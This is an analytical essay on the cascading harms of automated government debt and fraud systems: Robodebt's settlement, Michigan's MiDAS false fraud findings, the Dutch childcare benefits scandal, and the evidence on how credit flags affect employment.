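The casual worker could therefore claim her credit card interest. Bereaved relatives and others close to someone who died can also claim if the debt materially contributed to the death and they developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* uses the wording "materially contributed", which is an easier test to meet than showing that the person would otherwise have lived. This is a reasonable way to compensate families, but the number of successful claims won't measure how many deaths the scheme caused.

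The settlement does not compensate grief without a diagnosed illness, or fear about a debt the person never paid if that fear led to no financial loss or injury. People who answered the letter with income details, and whose debt the government then calculated from those details, get nothing. The settlement's categories also don't seem to cover someone who spent weeks finding old payslips and showed they owed nothing before the government raised any debt, even though this work was the administrative burden that Robodebt imposed.

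Losses that qualify can still be hard to prove. One objector to the settlement pointed out that people in severe hardship often could not afford medical help at the time, so they have no records of their illness. Beach expects the administrator to be sensible about missing documents.

Only about 34% of those eligible had registered. Beach did not take this as a sign of support or discontent, partly because many affected people plausibly struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. Those who missed the deadline can no longer claim, and any leftover compensation goes back to the government.

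## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: harm that outlasts the correction

Michigan's unemployment agency made the same averaging mistake as Centrelink, but it also accused people of fraud, an accusation that could multiply a supposed debt by five. Its $47 million system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), produced tens of thousands of fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency later reversed most of them and refunded millions of dollars, but some people were still dealing with the consequences years later.

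### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

The agency never published MiDAS's rules, so most of what we know about them comes from auditors, lawsuits and claimants' lawyers. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, MiDAS searched six years of records for discrepancies between what workers and employers reported. If a worker reported a layoff but the employer recorded that the worker had quit, the system accepted the employer's version.

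The system also spread a worker's wages evenly over the whole quarter. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015, lost his job in early February and claimed benefits. The agency divided his earnings by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had been earning $723.62 a week while claiming to be out of work.

After flagging someone, MiDAS sent a questionnaire to their account on the agency's website and allowed ten days for a reply. People had little reason to check that account once their benefits had ended. The form asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. In *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, the bankruptcy lawyer Gerdes (2016) quotes Michigan's auditor general, who found that a "yes" to the first question led to a fraud finding.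 A "no" could also lead to one if the person gave certain answers to the second question, such as needing the money. Not replying could lead to a fraud finding too, and the form did not warn people of that.

The person then received a letter about the finding and had 30 days to appeal before the agency began garnishing wages and tax refunds. In most cases no human reviewed any step, so MiDAS did much of what an AI agent might do in a benefit office, although it seems to have followed fixed rules.

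The penalty for fraud was up to four times the overpayment. At the full rate, someone who had allegedly received $1,000 too much owed that $1,000 plus a $4,000 penalty, or $5,000 before interest.

The auditor general examined 60 fraud findings, 46 of which concerned 22 people who had not answered the questionnaire. The agency had charged those 22 people $184,795 in penalties. The auditor general still concluded that the agency's attempts to contact them had met state and federal requirements, but recommended that it try harder.

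### What the error rates count

The best-known error rate, 93%, became public in December 2016, 16 months after the agency stopped letting the computer decide cases alone. It comes from the agency's review of 22,427 fraud findings, of which it overturned 20,965 (Associated Press, 2017). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* gives another common figure, more than 20,000 false findings out of about 50,000. That is roughly 40%, but it isn't an error rate, because the agency had not yet reviewed most of the 50,000.

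The agency finished its review in August 2017. The last three rows of this table come from Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) and the exact total in Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

| Findings counted | Total | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
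| Computer-only findings reviewed by the end of 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| All findings, as counted in 2016, most not yet reviewed | About 53,600 | At least 20,965 | Not an error rate |
| Computer-only findings that nobody appealed | 40,195 | About 34,000 | 85% |
| Unappealed findings with some staff involvement | 22,589 | About 10,000 | 44% |
| All unappealed findings | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

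In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl, a law professor who has represented people accused of fraud through MiDAS, applies the 93% error rate to more than 60,000 findings. At that rate, about 56,000 would be false, some 12,000 more than the agency reversed.

A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. The agency reported that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency had an interest in saying this, but its account is plausible because it is easy to make a mistake on a benefit form. These people still had a serious complaint, because the fourfold penalty should have applied only to fraud.

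Some reversals also resulted from missing evidence. Partway through its review of the staff-involved cases, the agency attributed 72% of reversals to averaged quarterly wages (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). It reversed findings based on these averages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Some of the claimants cleared this way may have been working while they claimed benefits.

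Findings that involved staff were reversed about half as often as computer-only ones, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so we can't attribute all of the difference to the staff. The reversal rate for staff-involved findings was still 44%, which is poor evidence that involving a human makes such a system safe.

### Where the debts went next

The links between a false finding and its later effects rest on different kinds of evidence.

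The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million it had taken from people. A class action over the seizures covered 8,205 people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, so the total number of people affected, including those with earlier seizures, must be higher. But many people lost nothing to the agency directly. Only 13% of the staff-involved reversals in the partial review led to a refund. The others often did not because the agency had not collected any of the penalty.

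*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a Michigan Supreme Court decision, describes one of the seizures. The agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency intercepted his tax refund the following June, before reviewing the information he had submitted. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible all along.

Bankruptcy is harder to assess. Undark reports, without naming a source, that more than 1,000 of the accused filed for it. Many of these people had lost their jobs during or after a severe recession, and some would have gone bankrupt without MiDAS. Nobody seems to have compared their bankruptcy rate with that of similar unemployed people.

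Court records show that bankruptcy might not erase the debt. According to Gerdes, the agency regularly asked judges to rule that both the overpayment and the penalty should survive bankruptcy. Several judges refused to treat the agency's finding as proof of fraud and looked at the facts themselves. Despite the system's high error rate, not everyone it accused was innocent. One of these judges found that a man had hidden part-time work during 102 weeks of claims, and he still owed $7,984 plus $31,416 in penalties.

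The evidence on foreclosures, repossessions and failed credit checks is mostly testimony. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* lists all three, relying on news reports and on Kohl's article. Brian Russell, an electrician, told Undark that the state took $11,000 from his tax refund and that he declared bankruptcy, skipped some of his diabetes treatment and moved into a friend's basement. His account is specific and fits what the agency was doing at the time. It shows that harms like these can follow from a seizure, but it doesn't show how often they did.

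### Findings that became final

The 30-day limit on appeals made errors last. Teddy Broe missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he no longer used. When he appealed in April 2015, the agency considered his appeal too late, and it took his tax refunds the next month. It later reconsidered and cleared him.

Even people who appealed in time had to wait. The backlog of unemployment appeals began growing before MiDAS and peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Judges upheld only 8% of the computer's fraud findings that reached them, so whether a finding stood depended heavily on whether anyone contested it.

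| Person | Amount demanded | Time from finding to reversal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant Bauserman | $19,910 | About 10 months | Court opinion |
| Teddy Broe | More than $8,000 | Almost 16 months | Court opinion |
| Theresa Martin | Almost $9,000 | About 18 months | Interview |
| Carmelita Colvin | More than $13,000 | Nearly 6 years | Interview |

These four people found lawyers, so their cases are not typical. People without lawyers may have waited longer for a reversal or never gotten one.

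People who were cleared did not immediately get their money back either. Martin told Northern Express (*Unemployed and Under Attack*, 2016) that after a judge dismissed the charges against her, she had to phone the agency every day to recover $5,200.

In January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement that stopped collection on the disputed findings until staff had reviewed each one and sent a new notice (Associated Press, 2017). But in March 2020 the director of a University of Michigan legal clinic testified that the state was probably still pursuing close to 20,000 of the people MiDAS had accused. The agency's review had left 18,856 findings in place, so she may have meant roughly the same group. If so, the disagreement is about how good the review was. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency was still garnishing some people who had missed the deadline, and that they could not get a hearing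 on the merits.

Colvin's case is a reason to doubt that the review caught everything. Her former employer had reported that she quit. At a hearing in late 2019, the employer admitted relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers, and a judge dismissed the case in early 2020. In the meantime, Colvin had finished a criminal justice degree and applied for a job with a county sheriff's office, which she says turned her down because of the fraud charge and the debt.

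Nor can a refund restore a credit record. Russell got most of his money back, but he really had gone bankrupt, and lenders could still see it. (Economists have studied what bad credit does to people's job prospects using much better data than Michigan's.)

### Damages for what a refund leaves out

Bauserman sued in September 2015, three weeks before the agency cleared him, and Broe later joined the case. They kept seeking damages after the agency returned their money. The agency argued that they could not claim damages from the state because they already had a remedy, the right to appeal the agency's decisions.

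In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against the agency by four votes to three. It held that people can seek damages when the state violates their rights under its constitution, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The majority decided that neither exception applied. An administrative appeal could not settle a constitutional question or compensate people for the further costs a seizure caused, and for some, like Broe, the deadline had passed before they knew they had a case.

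The dissenting judges thought either that only the legislature could create such a right to damages or that the case did not qualify under the test lower courts had been using. The ruling did not decide what MiDAS had done, because at that stage the court had to assume the allegations were true.

The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Because of a filing deadline, the settlement covered only people who had first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. Of the 8,205 eligible people, 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Each claimant was to receive more than the state had seized from them, on top of any earlier refund.

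The settlement also produced the best available count of downstream harm. It paid hardship awards, averaging $4,131, to 969 people for events such as bankruptcies and evictions. These people were 30% of those who filed claims, but people who had suffered more were probably more likely to file, so the share of all wrongly accused people who suffered such hardships could be much lower.

One woman drove from Florida to object that she had received nothing. An administrative judge had earlier ruled that she quit her job voluntarily, which she denied. The settlement judge sympathized but had no power to reopen that decision.

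### Collections in 2025 and 2026

Michigan cut the maximum fraud penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment after the scandal, but the agency's collections during the pandemic led to a second class action, *Saunders*. The suit accused the agency of demanding repayment before it had dealt with people's protests and appeals. The state paid $55 million to settle, and the court's final order in May 2025 lifted a pause on collections.

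That September the agency began notifying roughly 350,000 people that they owed a total of $2.7 billion, WKAR (2025) reported. These are newer overpayment debts, and many may be correct. People who cannot afford to repay can apply for a waiver. But the Michigan League for Public Policy says overpayment notices disappeared from people's online accounts during the pause, which led many to think the matter was over. As with MiDAS, people could owe money without any sign of it in their accounts.

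Pressure to find fraud has since increased. In June 2026 the US Department of Labor told states to tackle unemployment fraud or face penalties (Mulvihill, *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud*, 2026). In October, Michigan sued the Trump administration for ending funding meant to improve its unemployment system (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *AG Nessel Sues Trump Administration for Terminating Funding for Unemployment Insurance System*, 2026).

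### What to record besides the error rate

Suppose two agencies each make 1,000 false fraud findings a year. One corrects them all within two weeks, before it can garnish anything, and the other takes 18 months. Their error rates may be identical, but people wrongly held in debt spend about 500 months in total under those debts at the first agency and 18,000 at the second.

An assessment should therefore record the time from finding to reversal and, separately, the time from reversal to refund, since Martin had to fight for her money after she had won. It should include cases that are still open. An average of only the cases Michigan had corrected by August 2017 would have left out Colvin, who had already waited about three years and would wait more than two more. The assessment should also track the share of findings that become final without any reply, because in those cases the agency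 has heard only one side.

An assessment should also record which outside records are corrected after a reversal. *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) quotes US Representative Sander Levin, who welcomed the full review and wanted everyone wrongly accused to have "their record corrected". The results published that August give the number of reversals and the amount refunded, but do not cover records held elsewhere.

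An agency knows which employers it has told to withhold wages and which tax refunds it has intercepted, so it can correct those actions itself. It usually doesn't know which lenders, landlords or employers have since seen a person's bankruptcy or missed payment, and the records of these events are accurate anyway. But it could at least give the person a signed statement that the fraud finding was false. Colvin could have shown such a statement to the sheriff's office if the agency had cleared her before she applied.

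## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: from repayment demands to children taken into care

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly stopped or reclaimed the childcare benefits of more than 40,000 parents, and some of their children went into care. Investigators there have tried harder than those in Australia or Michigan to find out whether the original error caused the later harm. In 2025 a government commission concluded that the repayment demands had played a large part in the placements. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) had earlier compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign of such an effect. It has since abandoned a study of the children.

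### How a small gap became a full repayment

The childcare benefit helps parents who work or study pay for childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance, and parents cover the rest of the bill. A 2005 reform shifted responsibility for the accuracy of claims from childcare organisations to parents. *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), the report by the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen on children's placements in care, reports that some parents still left the paperwork to a childcare organisation or childminder. The tax authority held the parents responsible for any mistakes.

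For years, parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of a year's costs lost the whole year's benefit. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it accepted that the authority could award part of the benefit.

In this invented example, childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €10,000 and the parent owes the other €2,000, but she has proof of payment for only €1,500 of her share.

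| | All-or-nothing | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Benefit due | €0 | €9,583 |
| Amount to repay | €10,000 | €417 |

The same missing €500 costs her 24 times as much under the first rule. Stricter anti-fraud laws took effect in 2013 and 2014, and staff came to treat even small administrative errors as evidence of fraud.

### What the risk model and the fraud labels added

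From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications, and staff checked the ones with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

Many parents came under suspicion without being flagged by the model. A special team investigated childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud, and the authority could stop payments to all of an agency's clients without evidence against each client.

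The authority also kept a list of fraud suspicions, many of them unverified, covering about 270,000 people across taxes and benefits. Being on it could lead to stricter treatment later. A separate label, "intent or gross negligence", affected debts more directly, because the authority refused people with this label a payment plan based on what they could afford. Most of the parents interviewed for the commission had received this label or been called fraudsters. The label also affected people receiving rent, healthcare and child benefits. *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), a progress report by the state secretary in charge of compensation, states that about 4,800 of these people had received compensation by the end of 2025 because the authority had wrongly refused them a payment plan or debt settlement.

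The model therefore affected whom staff checked, while the recovery rule affected how much people owed and the label affected how easily they could get out of debt. A bias audit could have found the model's unequal selection, but improving the model would not have reduced a €10,000 demand to €417. With a proportional rule and the same model, people without Dutch nationality would still have faced more checks, but their debts would have been much smaller.

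Palmen also reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 complaints by the end of 2025. It found indirect discrimination in 27, direct discrimination in one and no discrimination in three. People who complain are not a random sample, so we can't infer from these rulings how common discrimination was.

### From one debt to several

One parent told the commission that after the authority labelled them a fraudster, they lost their benefits for health insurance and rent as well as childcare. They then fell behind on their rent and energy bills.

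Losing the childcare benefit could also reduce a family's earnings. Most parents in the commission's research lost a job or a place in education, often because they could no longer pay for childcare. Many put off paying health insurers and energy suppliers or took out expensive loans, and late fees and collection costs then added to their debts. Employers in finance dismissed some parents for being in debt. The fraud label kept parents out of debt counselling, often for several years. Some children took out student loans to support the household, putting part of the family's debt in their own names.

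The government later cancelled most of the public debts that recognised victims and their partners had built up before 2021.

| Public creditor | What it mainly collects from people | Cancelled by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority and benefits agency | Taxes and reclaimed benefits | €514.5 million |
| DUO | Student loans | €478.6 million |
| CAK | Healthcare contributions | €44.1 million |
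| UWV | Overpaid unemployment and disability benefits | €14.8 million |
| CJIB | Fines | €11.8 million |
| SVB | Overpaid pensions and child benefit | €1.3 million |
| LBIO | Maintenance payments | €0.2 million |

In addition, 21,227 people submitted about 242,000 private debts to a separate scheme, an average of about 11 each. The scheme had paid creditors €215.8 million by the end of 2025.

These sums show that many victims owed money to several creditors at once, but they do not measure how much debt the scandal caused. The government cancelled public debts regardless of their origin, so the DUO figure includes loans that parents would have taken out anyway. The private scheme generally paid only arrears, and it excluded most loans from friends and family.

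### What the commission found

The commission's members included academics, a former juvenile court judge and people who had lived through the scandal. It held formal sessions with 35 children (many now adults), 64 parents and about 25 experts. Researchers also analysed 74 anonymised case files from courts and child protection bodies. The families volunteered in response to invitations on a website, social media and postcards.

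The commission concluded that in almost all the families it spoke to, the scandal had done enough damage to lead eventually to a child being taken into care. It grouped families by their situation before the first repayment demand.

| Situation before the demand | Share of families | Commission's view of what would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| No notable problems | A quarter | Youth protection would very probably have had no role |
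| Manageable problems | More than a quarter | Parents would probably have coped, or needed less drastic measures |
| Serious problems, such as addiction or violence | More than a quarter | Hard to establish |

The remaining families did not fit these groups. In a few of them, the child was already in care before the demand arrived.

The commission's examples show how later institutions could mistake the effects of debt for bad parenting. One child began begging because the family had no money, and the begging became an argument for taking the child into care. Some parents could not afford to visit their children in care. Youth protection organisations and judges sometimes concluded that these parents had broken off contact or weren't interested enough, which made it harder for the children to return home. The begging and the lack of visits were real, just as the credit record in the invented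 case was accurate.

The commission accepted that individual workers sometimes struggled to see the cause of a family's problems, because the families often didn't understand what was happening to them. But it found that child protection staff had rarely analysed those problems thoroughly, so debts and poverty went unaddressed.

By calling many placements avoidable, the commission mostly means that they probably would not have happened if someone had dealt with the effects of the scandal earlier. It is considering better help after the repayment demand, whereas the table above concerns what would have happened without a demand. Politicians have combined these two claims. In a July 2025 debate, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Kritiek op het onderzoek van de jeugdbescherming naar de eigen rol*, the MP Inge van Dijk said that many placements were preventable and would not have happened without the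 scandal. Both claims may be true of the same child, but the first is a criticism of youth protection and the second of the tax authority.

The interviews are good evidence that debt could lead to a child being placed in care and of how this happened. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happened, because the families chose to take part and were looking back after the government had admitted wrongdoing. The case files are less affected by these problems, but debts that nobody asked about may be missing from them.

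### How many children went into care

Official counts of children taken into care have more than tripled since 2021, partly because they measure different things. The justice ministry produced its first count by matching court and child protection records with the list of recognised victims, according to the annexes to the commission's report (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, *Bijlagen Erfenis van onrecht*, 2025).

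| Source | Children | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CBS, October 2021 | 1,115 | Compulsory placements, 2015–2020 |
| CBS, April 2023 | 2,090 | Compulsory placements, January 2015 to June 2022 |
| Justice ministry, February 2024 | 3,103 | Court-authorised placements, dates unknown |
| Justice ministry, December 2024 | 3,532 | Court-authorised placements, dates unknown |

The CBS figure of 2,090 was 3.1% of the roughly 68,000 children it linked to recognised victims. CBS estimated it by counting children who had both a child protection order and youth care away from home. The figure leaves out placements that parents formally agreed to, although some parents agreed only because staff threatened to go to court. The ministry's count leaves these out too, but includes children who moved in with their other parent or a relative. It also has no dates, so it may include placements made before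 the repayment demand.

### Why interviews and statistics can disagree

In 2022 Statistics Netherlands (CBS) published a comparison of affected families with similar unaffected families. Affected families had more contact with child protection than families in general, but CBS found no sign that the scandal had made this contact more likely. This suggests that many of these families were already at higher risk, and that the repayment demands added little to that risk.

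An invented example shows how such a result could be compatible with the interviews. Suppose 300 of 10,000 affected children go into care, compared with 270 of 10,000 similar children. The best estimate is that the scandal caused 30 placements. But with numbers this small, the 95% margin of error is about 46 either way, so the true effect could be anything from zero to 76 extra placements. A statistician would report no significant difference, even though the scandal might have caused a quarter of the placements. All 300 families could still truthfully tell an interviewer that debt had made their lives worse, even if only 30 of the children would otherwise have stayed at home.

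To determine whether the debts led to children being taken into care, the commission would have needed to know how many families with such debts kept their children and how many similar families without them lost theirs. Interviewing more people whose children had gone into care could not have provided those numbers.

The comparison has its own weakness, as CBS's January 2025 letter to the commission shows. CBS had no reliable date for when each family first received a wrongful stop or demand, so researchers can't be sure they are matching families on their circumstances before the harm. Suppose a demand in 2012 pushed a family into poverty, but the data put the start of the harm in 2014. Researchers would match that family with others who were already poor in 2013 for other reasons, and the comparison would miss part of the damage. The 2022 result is therefore weak evidence that the scandal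 had no effect on placements.

### The study that CBS stopped

The commission had asked CBS to describe the affected parents and children before the scandal and again in 2024, including their incomes, work and housing. CBS refused on the advice of its internal ethics committee. It argued that figures about such an unusual group would be misleading without a comparison group, and that it could not construct one. Besides the missing start dates, it had no complete data on placements in unaffected families, because the ministry's list covered only recognised victims.

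The commission said the refusal had hampered its work. CBS was right that the data could not show what caused the placements, but a description of how these families were living in 2024 could still have helped the government decide what support they needed.

On 17 October 2025 CBS also ended a feasibility study on the children. CBS could not guarantee the quality of the results because no good before-and-after measurement was possible, according to a parliamentary exchange between an MP and the state secretary, *Vragen van het lid Jimmy Dijk (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Dijk and Palmen, 2025). It therefore remains unclear how much harm the children suffered.

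The MP, Jimmy Dijk, had asked about the student loans that children took out to help their parents. Palmen replied that combining loan records with the list of victims would show how many young people had loans, but not which loans the scandal had caused. She added that collecting the data would invade their privacy needlessly, because the government did not plan a general cancellation of the loans. The privacy concern is reasonable, but without the data nobody knows even the maximum number of young people who borrowed because of the scandal.

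To test a cascade like this one afterwards, researchers need to know who was affected and when, what their lives were like before, and what happened to similar people who were not affected. In Indiana, economists knew when each county had switched to the new system and had the same enrolment records for every county. In the Netherlands, the dates and much of the comparison data were missing, and the list of victims kept changing. About 14,740 parents were not recognised as victims in a first check but were recognised after a fuller assessment.

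An agency can easily record the date and reason each time it stops a benefit, and an assessment made before deployment could require this. The dates may be impossible to reconstruct ten years later. If compensation depends on proof of the whole chain of events, people the agency harmed may be denied it because those records are missing.

### Compensation and its cost

The Dutch scheme avoids some of this difficulty by paying standard amounts. Recognised parents get at least €30,000, and more if their losses under the formula are higher. The formula adds 25% of the amount the authority wrongly withheld or reclaimed, as compensation for material damage, and €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. A newer set of standard amounts for additional damage, paid to the parent, covers lost opportunities within the family, for example when a child left school early or took out a student loan.

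By the end of 2025, according to Palmen, 69,577 people had applied and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. The initial awards averaged about €40,400. The government had also paid 115,368 children up to €10,000 each.

The whole operation has a budget of about €11.3 billion for 2020 to 2028. That is roughly €258,000 for each recognised parent, but the budget also covers support from local councils, payments to children and former partners, and a compensation agency with almost 1,900 full-time posts.

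Decisions on additional damage have taken much longer than the initial awards. One of the main routes produced just over 1,300 settlements in 2025, although the government had planned for 14,000. People had also lodged 19,903 objections to the agency's decisions, of which 11,200 had been closed. The commission concluded that slow compensation had deepened the families' trauma and distrust, so the compensation process itself caused some of the later harm.

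### The payment pause

The government stopped enforcing people's tax and benefit debts while the compensation agency assessed their cases. It did this to give victims some peace, but about half of the roughly 100,000 people covered turned out not to be victims. *Vragen van het lid Inge van Dijk (CDA)* (Van Dijk and Eerenberg, 2026), another parliamentary exchange, describes what happened next.

The tax authority kept sending new bills but sent no reminders for them. For people who had applied before March 2023, the pause also covered debts that arose after they applied. The government cancelled victims' debts only if they dated from before 2021, so later bills could pile up. For example, a self-employed parent who owed €1,500 in income tax each year from 2021 to 2024, and paid none of it, would face a bill of €6,000 when the pause ended. If the agency decided she was not a victim, she would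 owe her older debts as well.

By April 2026 the authority had resumed collecting debts from about 64,000 people. It charged no interest for the pause and sent them two overviews of their debt first. Eerenberg, a state secretary at the finance ministry, accepted that it was unrealistic to expect everyone to keep track of their debts without guidance. He rejected cancelling the newer debts, partly because this would be unfair to people who had paid.

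In February 2026 the broadcaster NOS reported that the pause had put parents back in debt. Eerenberg could not say whether their debts had grown overall, because when the authority resumed ordinary collection, it deliberately removed the marker that identified them. Officials' reluctance to keep another label is understandable after a scandal about fraud labels, but without the marker the government cannot measure the harm its remedy may have caused. A separate research file that collection staff could not open might have allowed the government to measure that harm without labelling parents in the collection system.

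Some people may even have gained from the pause. Under income-based payment plans, people pay what they can afford for a fixed period, after which collection generally stops. Someone with several years of debt may therefore pay less in total than if they had paid each bill on time. Without data on what people eventually paid, we don't know how common either outcome is.

### Mapping arrears across public bodies

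CBS could not establish how the scandal had affected the children, but it has studied how people's debts to different public bodies overlap. At the request of CJIB, which collects fines, it examined arrears at seven bodies: the tax authority, the benefits agency, UWV, CAK, CJIB, DUO and SVB. *Vragen van de leden Kouwenhoven en Saris (beiden Nieuw Sociaal Contract)* (Kouwenhoven, Saris and Palmen, 2025) discusses the results, which cover everyone in arrears, whether or not the scandal affected them.

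| People in arrears with the benefits agency, 2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| Behind with no other body in the study | 64% |
| Also behind with the tax authority | 26.8% |
| Also behind with UWV | 3.4% |

About 36% therefore owed money to at least one other body. The figures do not show which debt came first or whether one caused another, and they leave out debts to landlords, energy companies and other private creditors.

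Even so, an agency could use such figures before it starts collecting. If it planned to pursue 10,000 people like those in the table, it could expect about 2,700 to be behind with the tax authority too. The agency and the tax authority could then agree on one affordable payment plan for each person, without needing to know which debt caused the other.

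## Credit records that reach employers and landlords

Some people whom Michigan wrongly accused of fraud reportedly failed credit checks later. Credit bureaus delete old information on fixed dates, so economists can study this kind of harm unusually well by comparing people who have just lost a bad mark with similar people who still have one. Their studies show that bad marks make it harder to borrow. The effect on jobs is less consistent. It was substantial among poor borrowers in Sweden but close to zero in a much larger American sample.

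### From a missed payment to a credit report

Three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, compile most American credit reports. A lender reports a missed payment to them as part of the history of that card or loan, and if a collection agency takes over the debt, the agency may report it too (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019, *Bad Credit, No Problem?*). The bureaus also add bankruptcies from court records.

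Lenders usually see all this plus a credit score. The most common scores predict whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a new loan within two years. Employers usually get a version of the report without the score. Landlords use credit reports to screen tenants, and about 60% of employers surveyed in 2010 ran credit checks on at least some applicants, according to Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*

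American credit bureaus must delete late payments after seven years. Most bad marks last three years in Sweden, six in Britain and Canada, and 15 in Brazil. If a US benefit office takes three months to correct a mistake that made someone pay a bill late, the bad mark could stay on their record for almost seven years after the correction.

### Swedish defaults that disappeared early

In Sweden, anyone planning to enter a contract with someone can look up that person's credit record. Banks see every default, while employers see only a flag showing whether the person has any.

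Swedish law required the registries to delete defaults after three years. Until October 2003, they did this in a single batch every 31 December. Then, after a computer upgrade, they began deleting each default exactly three years after recording it. Someone who defaulted at the start of February 2000 therefore had the default on record eight months longer than someone who defaulted at the start of February 2001. Both defaulted before anyone announced the change, so neither could have planned around it.

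Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, used this accident to measure how the flag affected people's employment. The table shows how long, on average, the flag lasted beyond three years.

| Default recorded | Extra time with the flag |
|---|---|
| February–May 2000 | 6 months |
| August–November 2000 | Half a month |
| February–May 2001 | None |
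| August–November 2001 | None |

As in the Indiana study, the economists compared changes between groups to separate the effect from wider economic trends. They also allowed for differences between people who default early and late in the year:

effect = (early 2001 − late 2001) − (early 2000 − late 2000)

Each term is the change in a group's employment from before the deletion to after it. The result is the effect of losing the flag about five and a half months sooner.

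The sample was 15,232 people who had used pawnbrokers, only 43% of whom had worked throughout a typical year. Losing the flag sooner made them 2.8 percentage points more likely to work throughout the year of the deletion. That effect faded the next year, but the effect on having any wages lasted. Wages rose by about $480, or roughly $1,000 if scaled to a full year without the flag. Borrowing rose by only a quarter as much. The abstract of the published version (Bos et al., 2018) reports an employment effect of 3 percentage points for a full extra year of negative credit information, so the effect per month may be smaller than the earlier paper suggests.

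Two checks suggest that people worked more because employers no longer saw the flag, rather than because better access to credit let them, for example, buy a car and commute. Spouses' incomes did not change, though they might have if the whole household had needed credit in order to work. And borrowing rose only among people who had several defaults deleted, while employment rose about equally for people with many defaults and people with few. The equal rise in employment makes sense if employers were reacting to the flag, because they couldn't see how many defaults lay behind it.

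People also moved more often after losing the flag, which suggests that landlords had been turning some of them away. This evidence is indirect and much weaker than the evidence about lenders. The economists calculate that moving could explain at most a quarter of the effect on employment.

### American bankruptcy flags

Dobbie and colleagues compared people who had filed for two kinds of personal bankruptcy. In Chapter 7, people give up some of their assets and the court cancels most of their debts. In Chapter 13, they keep most of their assets and repay part of what they owe over three to five years. Credit bureaus delete Chapter 13 flags after seven years and Chapter 7 flags after ten, so Chapter 7 filers can serve as a comparison group when the Chapter 13 flags disappear.

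The credit results come from about 300,000 people.

| Outcome | Before deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score, immediately | 594 | +9 |
| Share with a mortgage, after one year | 41.0% | +2.0 points |
| Credit card limit, after three years | $2,784 | +$1,328 |
| Credit card balance, after three years | $1,819 | +$781 |

The jobs results come from tax records on about 3.5 million people. Three years after the deletion, employment had risen by 0.2 percentage points. The data rule out an employment effect above 0.4 points and an earnings gain above 0.4%. The effects were also small for minorities and in the weak job market after the financial crisis. There were some signs of a benefit for people who were out of work, and in finance, where credit checks are most common, but those results changed with the statistical model.

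Lenders may care about an old bankruptcy when employers apparently don't because it helps predict missed payments but is nearly useless for predicting whether someone will keep a job. The economists looked at people whose bankruptcy flags had recently disappeared from their credit records, so that new lenders and employers could no longer see the flags. These people were 11.1 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a mortgage than people who had never filed, whose rate was 11.7%. But they were about as likely as other new hires to be in the same job three years later.

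### Why the two results differ

If the flag came off people's credit records sooner, about 280 more out of every 10,000 people like those in the Swedish study would work for the whole year, and about 20 more out of every 10,000 like those in the American study would have jobs.

Dobbie and colleagues' main explanation is that financial trouble is much rarer in Sweden, so an employer there learns more from a bad mark. Fewer than 1% of Swedish households had a mortgage in arrears, while about 21% of American households were late on some debt. The Swedish marks were also only three or four years old, and the people in the Swedish sample were poorer and less attached to the labor market. Any of these differences could matter, and the two studies can't separate their effects.

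An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that bad credit will or won't hurt people's job prospects. The American result is about old bankruptcies, and its authors warn that employers may give more weight to recent ones or to other kinds of default. It provides little evidence about job prospects in the first years after filing for Brian Russell, the Michigan electrician who went bankrupt after the state took his tax refund.

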